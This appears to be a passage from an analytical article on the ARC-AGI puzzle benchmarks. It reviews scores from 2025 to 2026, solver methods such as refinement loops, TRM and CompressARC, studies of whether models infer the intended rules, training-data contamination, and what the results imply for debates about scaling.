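This 60% is almost the same as the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues found for people given two attempts at ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's launch table makes the new version look slightly harder for people because it uses their figure for three attempts, 64.2%. The researchers recruited the two groups differently, and the groups worked in different places, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it fits the designers' claim that they made the puzzles harder for machines without making them much harder for people, apart from the extra time.

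ARC Prize also used the results to make the evaluation sets similarly difficult. The public, semi-private and private sets each contain 120 tasks, and average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. If a program does much better on the public set than on the others, the most likely explanation is now that its developers had already seen the public tasks or its training data included them.

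Participants also filled in a survey. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between participants' performance and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, and concluded that the tasks measure general problem-solving. They also found no relationship with self-reported aptitude for puzzles. People who are good at puzzles should do well on these tasks, so the survey may have been too crude to detect such differences.

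### From 3% to 95%

The table gives a selection of ARC-AGI-2 scores. They are for the semi-private set, except that NVARC's is for the private one.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | — |
| November 2025 | NVARC | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
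| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Early 2026 | Johan Land's system | 72.9% | — |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | — |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | — |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | — |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | — |

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize also estimated that o3-preview would score about 4% on it at low compute, and perhaps 15 to 20% at high compute for thousands of dollars per task. It based the estimate on the tasks it had carried over from ARC-AGI-1. If the estimate was roughly right, models a year later scored far higher for a few dollars per task.

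Models passed the average human score of 60% early in 2026. OpenAI itself reported a score of 95.0% for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but ARC Prize's *Results* now lists the same figure for the GPT-6 family. Differences between the leading models mean very little at this level. One task out of 120 is worth 0.8 points, which is the whole gap between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and a score of 95% has a standard error of about two points.

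The benchmark can still separate weaker models. Among the models that ARC Prize added in October 2026, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1%, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5%, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%, which is lower than o3's score in 2025.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 are now so high that the benchmark has little room left to measure progress. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% for that model in July, and by November ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were tied for the top score at 98.5%. These ten may all be failing the same one or two tasks. If so, someone should check whether those tasks have a clear answer.

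Models also need far less computation for ARC-AGI-1 than they once did, although the amount varies greatly with the setting. At low compute, o3-preview used an average of 335,000 tokens per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on the same task. One task proves little about the average, but it shows that a long chain of reasoning may result from the setting rather than the puzzle's difficulty.

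### Loops around commercial models

Berman's 2024 solver had already shown how much a refinement loop could improve a language model's results. In 2025 these loops improved in two ways. Berman's new version evolved its candidate rules in English instead of Python, which helps with rules that are easy to say but awkward to code. But a language model has to carry out the English instructions, and it may make mistakes that a computer running Python would not. Another entrant, Eric Pang, kept to Python but had his program build a library of functions that had worked in earlier solutions, so it could reuse them in later ones.

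Poetiq, a company that builds on other firms' models, wrapped a loop of this sort around Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. That is a 38-fold increase in cost, with a gain of a little over four points for each doubling of cost. Poetiq reported that the same loop brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score at about $60 per task.

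Opus 4.5 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro without the loop, but did not stay ahead with it. This may be because the loop helps with puzzles that a model solves only some of the time. If two models can solve much the same puzzles but one is less consistent, enough checking and retrying will bring their scores level.

In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) predicted that AI companies would build such improvements into their own products. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% at $1.90 per task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. It almost matched the score of Poetiq's system at about a sixteenth of the price. We don't know how much of the gain came from anything like a refinement loop, since OpenAI could also have trained the model better or on more relevant data. But a reasoning model can do some refinement within a single chain of thought. ARC Prize quotes passages in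 which Opus 4.5 identifies a puzzle constraint that its current answer breaks, then searches for a different answer.

Chollet and colleagues use "refinement loop" very broadly, applying it to programs that revise code, to test-time training (which revises a network's weights), and to long chains of thought. By that definition, almost every successful method of 2025 was a refinement loop, and so were most of those that worked in 2024. The term captures something the methods share, since each keeps working on the particular puzzle it is given, but it doesn't help explain why some score 8% and others 54%.

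### The 2025 contest

The commercial models had no fixed limit on computing power. Entrants in ARC Prize's 2025 contest on Kaggle had 12 hours on four graphics processors, without internet access, to solve 240 tasks. That works out at three minutes per task, about as long as a person takes. The contest drew 1,455 teams, and again nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize. (In 2026, the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, ARC Prize kept the 85% target but promised the main prize to the top entry regardless.)

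| Place | Team | Private set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2 | The ARChitects | 16.53% |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% |
| 5 | G. Barbadillo | 6.53% |

The winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the NVARC team, built on the ARChitects' entry from the year before. Before the contest, they generated many synthetic puzzles and trained a small language model on them. During the contest, their system used test-time training on each new puzzle. They combined its answers with those of components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network whose paper won the contest's best-paper prize.

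NVARC's low cost of $0.20 per task largely results from the rules. ARC Prize valued the computing time at about $50 per submission, or about 21 cents for each of the 240 tasks. This excludes what the team spent on making the puzzles and training the model beforehand. Even so, a small model that anyone can download and run offline did far better on ARC-AGI-2 than the released o3 had six months earlier.

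The ARChitects switched to a masked-diffusion model for 2025. Their old model wrote out each grid one cell at a time, in reading order, as most language models do. The new one starts with the output cells hidden and fills them in over several passes, so it can revise earlier guesses based on later ones. The team also gave it a representation of the grid's two dimensions. This design addresses the difficulty with grids that Bober-Irizar had described. The new model scored much higher than the team's 2024 system, but the team changed too much at once to show which part was responsible.

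MindsAI again relied on test-time training and on voting over transformed versions of each puzzle. The three leading entries of 2025 all built on methods that had scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-1. Their scores of 24% and below on ARC-AGI-2 are some evidence that the new version was harder, and that improving the same methods was only part of what was needed.

SOAR, described in a prize-winning paper by Julien Pourcel and two collaborators, generates its own practice data. It uses a language model to search for programs, then fine-tunes the model on the record of that search so that it proposes better programs next time. Li and colleagues had needed people to write 160 solutions before a language model could generate more from them. SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a set of human solutions or hand-written grid operations, though its language model had learned to program from code that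 people wrote.

### Very small networks

The most surprising results of 2025 came from networks that started with random weights and were never trained on text. The first to attract attention was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), by Guan Wang and colleagues. It has two linked modules, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly, a design inspired by the brain.

In August 2025, ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an ablation study that removed or replaced parts of the model to see how much each one contributed. The two-module design mattered little, since an ordinary network of similar size did nearly as well. The outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in to be improved, mattered much more. So did training on demonstrations from the same tasks used to test the model, which makes the method closely related to test-time training.

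Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the loop and needs only one network. It has 7 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the Llama models that Akyürek and Li had used. The network works with three things: the puzzle $x$, its current answer $y$, and a set of numbers $z$ that serves as a scratchpad. It proceeds as follows:

1. The network updates the scratchpad $z$ several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the scratchpad's previous contents.
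2. It then updates the answer $y$, using the scratchpad and the previous answer.
3. It repeats both steps up to 16 times, so that later rounds can correct mistakes in earlier answers.

During training, the network has to produce a good answer after each round, so it learns to improve whatever answer it has. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, about nine times what GPT-4o scored on its own in 2024, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Running a small network many times gives it some of the depth of a large one, without the extra weights that could memorize the training examples.

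CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has just 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It uses no pretraining, no collection of practice puzzles and no search through candidate programs. For each new puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The method relies on the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of them, counting both the explanation and any corrections it needs. Listing every cell of every grid takes many bits. If "red shapes move until they touch blue" accounts for the outputs, the description can give the rule and the inputs and omit the outputs. CompressARC searches for a short description by adjusting its network's weights, with one penalty for the information the network uses and another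 for the cells it gets wrong. Its answer to the test is the output grid that the compressed description implies.

CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, about as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did without a loop, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC roughly approximates a learner that always picks the shortest program consistent with its data. Under Chollet's formula, such a learner can succeed only at tasks with no generalization difficulty, so the ARC-AGI-1 result suggests that a fair share of those tasks demanded little generalization in this technical sense. The much lower score on ARC-AGI-2 fits the designers' claim that the new tasks demand more, although longer rules and larger grids would also make a short description harder to find.

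The comparison is only rough because CompressARC has priors. Its designers built symmetries into the network, so transforming a puzzle transforms the answer in the same way. Gurevich's objection about the choice of programming language also applies to its descriptions. But the designers could state their assumptions in a few pages, which nobody can do for a language model trained on much of the web. In this respect, CompressARC comes closer than any commercial system to the controlled test of learning that Chollet wanted in 2019.

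### What dollars per task measure

Since launching ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize has reported a cost alongside each score. It gave two reasons. Brute-force search would eventually solve the puzzles with unlimited money, and ARC Prize doesn't want to call that intelligence. Cost also seemed the easiest measure to compare between people and machines.

Human and model costs are hard to compare. ARC Prize put the human cost at $17 per task, which reflects the pay needed to get people to attend, and guessed that the true lower limit was $2 to $5. In the full study, participants attempted about 26 test inputs per session and solved about 16, so they were paid less than $9 per input attempted. The $17 may therefore be closer to a cost per solved task, whereas a model's cost is averaged over all tasks, including those it fails.

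A person's fee also pays mostly for time. In a September 2026 post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tried pricing only the energy that the brain uses, at 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. By that method, 2.7 minutes of thought about an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle costs around 0.02 cents, roughly 1/90,000 of the person's fee. At $1.90 per task, GPT-5.2 was much cheaper than paying a person but cost about 10,000 times as much as the brain's energy.

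Model prices have a similar problem, because what a company charges per token depends on its hardware, profit margin and competitors. ARC Prize's estimates for o3-preview changed several times although the model did not. Dollars per task still help buyers judge whether a system is worth its price, and they are accurate enough to identify extreme cases, such as a score that cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

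Cost per task is a poor guide to skill-acquisition efficiency as Chollet defined it. His formula counts information but not computation, while cost per task counts computation at test time and ignores everything that happened earlier. Training a model on a million practice puzzles could therefore lower its cost per task while making it less intelligent by Chollet's measure. CompressARC, by contrast, needs 20 minutes of computation for a puzzle that people usually finish in under a minute, but it uses hardly any relevant information beyond the puzzle and the symmetries built into the system.

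In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI systems could reach the 85% target through engineering alone, but that closing the gap in efficiency would take new scientific ideas. Within months, commercial models had passed 85% on the semi-private set, though without the contest's limits on computing. The price of a given score had already fallen sharply, apparently without any new idea of the kind they had in mind. This counts against their claim about efficiency if efficiency is measured in dollars. But the falling price is almost no evidence about whether models can learn from little information, because developers may have lowered it through more training. ARC Prize suspected that the newer models had learned the puzzle format from their training data.

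ARC-AGI-2 can't show whether one solver needs fewer examples than another, because every solver receives the same few demonstrations at the start. In its September 2026 post, ARC Prize distinguishes cost efficiency, which concerns the computing resources a system uses, from action efficiency, which concerns how much experience of an environment it needs. Measuring action efficiency requires a test in which solvers gather their own information, as Chollet had wanted in 2019.

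## Whether high-scoring models find the intended rules

ARC Prize scores only the output grid, so a solver gets full credit for a correct grid even if it used the wrong rule. Suppose a puzzle's designer meant "remove the top and bottom objects", and a model removes the two smallest. If those are the same two objects, the output is correct, but the model's rule will fail on a grid where one of the two smallest objects is in the middle. A score of 95% therefore doesn't show how often a model found the intended rule. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute have done much of the research on this question.

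### Many puzzles on one concept

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, pointed out that a program can solve one counting puzzle without being able to count in general. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten easy puzzles for each by hand, with three test inputs per puzzle. In one sameness puzzle the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape, and in another only the lines that run in the same direction. They reasoned that a solver that gets most of a concept's puzzles right probably has a rich understanding of that concept.

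Solvers had three guesses at each of the 480 test inputs. On average across the concepts, people got 91% right, Wind's program from the 2020 contest got 51%, and GPT-4 got 19%. People scored at least 83% on every concept, while Wind's program scored between 23% (copying) and 77% (extending things to a boundary). The human average excludes 67 of the 482 participants because they failed very simple puzzles or gave empty explanations such as "Nice".

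### The rules that models and people state

According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), ConceptARC's premise is that high performance across variations of a concept indicates a robust understanding of it. In 2025 o3 solved 77% of the inputs on the first guess, compared with 73% for people, so by this standard its understanding was about as robust as theirs. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested the premise by asking for the rule as well as the grid.

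The researchers gave the 480 inputs to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and had each model state its rule in English. The models read the puzzles as digits and could run Python code. For comparison, the researchers used explanations that people had written in the 2023 study. They then judged whether each rule was intended, unintended but still fit the demonstrations, or wrong because it didn't fit them. The table shows these classifications for answers with the right grid.

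| Solver | Right grid, first guess | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Many of the unintended rules relied on the arbitrary digits that stand for colours. For one puzzle, o3's rule took the odd colour to be the one with the higher number, which happened to be true in both demonstrations. Another puzzle required finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which presumably works because the shapes above hide part of the bottom one. Claude's rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test inputs, so extra tests of the same sort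 would not have exposed it.

The published percentages imply that o3 got 264 of 275 inputs right (96%) when it stated the intended rule, but only 76 of 137 (55%) when it stated an unintended one. o3 may use shortcuts more often on hard puzzles, which would explain some of the gap. But its grids matched its stated rules 98% of the time, so most of the wrong grids in the second group probably resulted from the rule it chose rather than from mistakes in drawing the grid.

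A match between a model's rule and its grid doesn't prove that the model used the rule, since it could have found the grid some other way and then written a rule to fit it. The models also don't seem to use a consistent strategy for each input. When the researchers ran 48 of the inputs three times each, a model's rules fell into the same class every time for only about 55% of those inputs.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks in the table. If people had used an unintended or wrong rule every time their explanation was unclear or missing, the human total would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is an extreme assumption, and among the explanations the researchers could classify, the figure is 9%. But the 2023 study had already excluded people who gave nonsensical explanations, which probably made the remaining ones look better. People also saw coloured pictures, where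 no colour is "higher" than another, so they couldn't take o3's numerical shortcuts. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested people on grids of digits. They reply that they are disputing the inference from high scores on digits to humanlike abstraction, and the table is evidence against that inference, whatever people would do with digits.

When the models received pictures instead, their scores fell sharply. o3 solved 5.6% of the inputs without Python and 29.2% with it, but wrote the intended rule for 40% of them. Gemini solved only 5.8% but wrote the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong or put objects slightly out of place, much as earlier models had trouble with large grids of digits. A score can therefore also understate how often a model finds the intended rule.

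### Ten test inputs for every puzzle

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. They reviewed 1,600 of these by hand and gave each puzzle ten test inputs. All the language models they tested are publicly downloadable. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the inputs right. It solved at least one input for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

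Qwen could have found a puzzle's intended rule and still failed some of its ten inputs. A solver that always knew the rule and drew each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right for only 35% of the puzzles. We can't tell from these scores how often Qwen had the wrong rule and how often it applied the right one incorrectly.

The researchers also trained VARC, a network with about 18 million weights, from scratch on the puzzles' demonstrations. With the usual three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten inputs for 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so for 58%, more than any of the language models solved with three. VARC can evidently learn rules that generalize, but it needs far more experience than the puzzles normally provide, which makes it less intelligent by Chollet's definition.

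There is also some evidence of abstraction inside Qwen. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity after it had read each puzzle's demonstrations. They checked whether this activity was more similar to the activity for a puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, or for one with a different operation. The puzzle with the same operation would be the closer match 50% of the time by chance, but it was the closer match up to 73% of the time, with the peak partway through the network. The figure fell only to 72% when the researchers compared puzzles whose grids looked alike, so the appearance of the grids explains little of the effect. When they grouped puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. Nobody has yet shown that Qwen uses this information to produce its answers.

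### Five uses of one rule

Someone who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave models the demonstrations of an ARC puzzle and asked for five other things:

- a Python program that carries out the rule
- a verdict on each of five new pairs of grids, some of which break the rule
- a new pair that follows the rule
- a repaired version of a pair that breaks it
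- a possible input for a given output

The puzzles were the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new ones, called P-ARC, which the researchers wrote and guessed to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and programs checked their answers.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1: right grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five uses | P-ARC: right grid | P-ARC: all five uses |
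|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Part of the drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model with an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each use would pass all five only 59% of the time. To see whether variety exposes failures that repetition would miss, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. Five different uses revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five attempts at a single use. But without the request for a new pair, the gap nearly disappears (15.0% against 14.4%). Most of these failures look like ordinary unreliability. The change in the ranking is better evidence that the five uses measure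 something the grid score misses, because Kimi has the lowest grid score on ARC-AGI-1 but passes all five uses almost twice as often as MiniMax.

The researchers put more weight on cases in which a model had written a program that solved the demonstrations and the original test. When the model then made a mistake using the rule in another way, its program agreed with the mistaken answer only 21% of the time. A correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, so the frequency of the mistakes is more informative. Across the five models, the ARC-AGI-1 counts imply that a model with a correct program still misjudged 7% of the candidate pairs, made up an invalid pair 16% of the time, and failed to find a valid input 10% of the time. The researchers posed each request in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again each time, whereas a person would probably remember it.

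PotARCin also lacks a human score. For P-ARC, the researchers checked only that at least one colleague other than the puzzle's author could produce the right grid. Many people who are good at ARC puzzles can't write Python, so they would fail the first use on every task. It is harder to excuse the models for accepting between 47% and 71% of the wrong grids that people had made on P-ARC. These grids typically came from a related but mistaken reading of the rule, so a solver with only a rough idea of the rule would find them plausible.

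### Puzzles that suit transformers

Shortcuts were much more common for some concepts than for others. Of the stated rules that fit the demonstrations, Beger and colleagues classed 71% as unintended in puzzles about overlapping shapes and 52% in puzzles about cleaning up noise. In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) look for the cause of uneven performance in the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, and a standard one has no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. "Neural affinity" is their term for how well a kind of task suits a transformer.

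Ingram and Merritt sorted the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 into nine categories and judged 35% of them poorly suited to transformers, including tasks that need a repeated procedure and tasks that involve packing shapes into a space. They then fine-tuned a small transformer, with 1.7 million weights, separately on each of 302 tasks. On 210 of these, the network got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the whole grids. They conclude that it had learned local patterns but could not combine them.

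The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. If a network gets each cell right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all of a 100-cell grid right less than 1% of the time. Also, in many puzzles most cells are the same in the input and output, so a network can get 80% of them right by copying the input.

Ingram and Merritt's reanalysis of ViTARC is better evidence. In the ViTARC experiment, another team trained a separate transformer for each of the 400 tasks, using up to a million examples per task. The networks solved an average of 78% of test cases for the kind of task that Ingram and Merritt had judged most suitable, and 52% for the least suitable kinds. The network for one packing task solved none, and a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason.

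Both experiments used networks that answer directly. A reasoning model can write down intermediate results and build on them, and the Tiny Recursive Model gets extra steps by running its network repeatedly. Ingram and Merritt suggest that this kind of repetition provides what a plain transformer lacks. Their claim that ARC failures come from the architecture, not from scale or data, may hold for small single-pass networks, but it is hard to extend to commercial models given their later scores.

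### Gemini and the colour code

Chollet and colleagues think a reasoning model's performance depends on its knowledge. In their view, such models reliably master a field when their pretraining covered it well and their answers can be checked. They add that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way, though they don't test this. If they are right about the models, a high ARC score may partly reflect how many ARC-like puzzles the training data contained.

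ARC Prize's main evidence that models have trained on ARC material comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which is the colour code ARC uses. ARC Prize inferred that the training data must have included a good deal of ARC material, but could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the score.

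Knowing that 3 means green doesn't help anyone find a rule. A model could also learn the color code from the web, without any special effort by its developer. The quotation matters because a model that has learned the code has probably also learned other things about ARC, including the kinds of rule ARC's designers like.

As a rough measurement, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in the stated-rule study and ran GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation sets. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits, but the model may also process rows of punctuation less accurately. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help separate these explanations, because the characters would stay familiar while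 the colour code changed. The substitution also removes only one kind of familiarity, since a model trained on thousands of ARC-style rules can still apply them when the digits become symbols.

### Leaked answers, practice and general improvement

"Contamination" can refer to several problems with different implications. The worst is a leak, in which the training data include the answers to the test tasks, so a model can score well without inferring anything. ARC Prize's hidden tasks rule out simple recall as long as they stay hidden, which is a good reply to the suggestion that models have just memorized the published solutions. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the semi-private tasks are less secure, but do not report a leak. Testing models on new tasks would reveal a leak, because leaked answers help only with the tasks they belong to.

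Hidden puzzles don't protect against practice on similar ones. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, a model trained on the public ones, or on many imitations, will do better on both. Testing on new puzzles of the same type won't reveal the effect either. OpenAI trained o3-preview on public ARC puzzles, which is practice of this kind.

Defenders of the scores can reply that every hidden puzzle has its own rule, so even a person who has solved hundreds of ARC puzzles still has to work out the next one. Chollet and colleagues partly agree, writing that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" and can adapt to tasks some distance from what they know. How much a solver has to infer depends on how far the new rule is from the ones it has practised. A puzzle that combines two familiar operations in an unfamiliar order leaves less to discover than one in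 which both operations are new. Nobody has measured this distance for the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and developers don't publish the training data needed to do so.

General improvement should also show up in tasks unrelated to coloured grids. Chollet and colleagues point out that in 2025 reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at the world finals of a university programming contest. Practice on ARC puzzles is very unlikely to explain those results, so at least some of the rise in ARC scores probably came from better general reasoning. But mathematics and programming have plenty of training material and answers that a computer can check, so we can't infer from these results how well the same models would do in a field with little of either.

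## What the 2024 and 2025 scores were taken to show about scaling

By mid-2024 the case against scaling that rested on ARC came down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency.
2. ARC measures skill-acquisition efficiency.
3. Larger pretrained models do not score better on ARC.
4. So training ever larger language models will not yield general intelligence.

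ARC Prize says it launched its 2024 contest partly to make people aware of the limits of scaling. It thought a lot of money depended on the question. It estimated that in 2023 and 2024 investors put about $20 billion into new language-model startups and only about $200 million into startups it classed as working on AGI.

Anyone who rejects the first premise can ignore ARC. Aguilera Briones describes two definitions that would allow this. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, and places leading language models at its first level. A proposal by 33 authors, based on a psychological theory of human abilities, requires a system to match the versatility of a well-educated adult. But most of the people who argued over o3 were willing to use Chollet's terms, so they disputed the other two premises and the inference to the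 conclusion.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if scores stay low at still larger sizes and "training" means pretraining, a condition that became important with o3.

### GPT-4.5 and the third premise

As worded, the third premise was already false, because GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI-1 and GPT-4o scored 5%. Chollet and colleagues write that developers scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024 while the best ARC score stayed around 34%, but specialized contest programs held that record, not plain language models. The language models gained five points over four tenfold increases in scale, or a little over one point per increase. At that rate, a model would need more than sixty further tenfold increases to reach 85%.

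That extrapolation is unreliable because scores need not rise in a straight line. If a puzzle takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve about 3% of such puzzles. At 90% per step it will solve about 35%, and at 97% about 74%. A defender of scaling could therefore argue in 2024 that the models had been improving and that the scores would soon show it.

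GPT-4.5 was a fair test of this hope. It was a much larger model without reasoning training, which OpenAI released in February 2025, after announcing o3. According to ARC Prize, it scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* reports a 2025 talk in which Chollet treated the ARC-AGI-1 score as clear evidence that larger pretraining alone does not produce flexible intelligence. He compared it with the scores above 95% that very able people get. The average person in LeGris and colleagues' study solved about 60% of the public evaluation tasks, so the gap is smaller than his comparison suggests, but still large.

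Later that year, Chollet (2025) put it more strongly in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*: "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." The ARC scores alone can't establish a plateau. GPT-4.5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o, but with 100 tasks the difference has a standard error of about four points, so the data fit a doubling about as well as no change.

The scores show that reasoning training was a far cheaper way to improve results than scaling. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 3, a plain language model, at 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Grok 3 mini, a much smaller reasoning model, scored 16.5% on its low setting. Both models cost about one cent per task.

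GPT-4.5's score also does not show whether larger pretraining helps once a developer adds reasoning training. The same post allows one weak comparison, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4, with the same allowance of reasoning tokens. Opus cost more than three times as much per task. On ARC-AGI-1, Opus scored 35.7% and Sonnet 40%, while on ARC-AGI-2, Opus scored 8.6% and Sonnet 5.9%. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

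A safer version of the third premise is that pretraining alone raises ARC scores slowly, which people who disagree on most other points can accept.

### A success for scaling

Some researchers took o3 as proof that scaling works. OpenAI's Nat McAleese, for example, attributed o3's lead over o1 to more reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it claimed that large-scale reinforcement learning follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining had. On this view, the critics had found one kind of scaling weak and wrongly dismissed the rest. McAleese and his colleagues accept the premise that ARC measures something general, and their argument depends on it, because otherwise o3's score would not be evidence of general ability.

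DeepSeek's R1-Zero is good evidence for the scaling view. Reinforcement learning alone raised the underlying language model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from about 40% to 71%. R1-Zero scored only 14% on ARC-AGI-1, but ARC Prize, which has been skeptical of scaling, called it the prototype of "a potential scaling regime with zero human bottlenecks".

The meaning of "scaling" has changed. ARC Prize wrote in a June 2025 post that o3-preview "marked the end of AGI scaling exclusively through pre-training", and complained that the industry had led the public to believe this moment would never come. If advocates of scaling promise that bigger pretraining runs will be enough, and then count reinforcement learning, search and voting as scaling when those help, no result could prove them wrong.

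Defenders of scaling can reply that they were betting on general-purpose methods plus more computation, and that reinforcement learning is an old method that developers applied to the same kind of network. If a high ARC score is a sign of progress toward general intelligence, this reply is convincing against the strong form of the critique, which rules out any system built around a language model. It doesn't answer the weak form, which was only about pretraining.

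If this interpretation is right, general-purpose models should get steadily better at a new benchmark of unfamiliar tasks as developers add reinforcement learning and test-time computation. The first scores could be low, but they should rise with each new generation, even if developers never train the models on that type of task or add a new kind of component. A long plateau despite much more computation would count against this interpretation.

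### Adaptation as the missing ingredient

Chollet drew nearly the opposite lesson on the day of the announcement. He wrote for ARC Prize that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", and said, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He and Knoop kept the first two premises, and the third in its safer form, but limited the conclusion to pretraining. They argued that doing what developers had done from 2019 to 2023 at a larger scale would not be enough because it lacked test-time adaptation, which o3 had.

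Chollet could fairly claim to have asked for something like o3. In 2019 he recommended solvers that write programs, and in his o3 post he recalls describing program search guided by deep learning as the best path to AGI. He also admitted that o3, as he imagined it working, wasn't quite what he had in mind, since its "programs" were in English. Chollet and colleagues add that every top team in the 2024 contest used some form of test-time adaptation.

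The word "architecture" is the weak part of his claim. If McAleese's description is right, o3 had no new architecture, and its adaptive behaviour came from training and increased with more of it. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, called the result "a very impressive leap in performance" but cautioned that outsiders knew too little about how the o-series models work.

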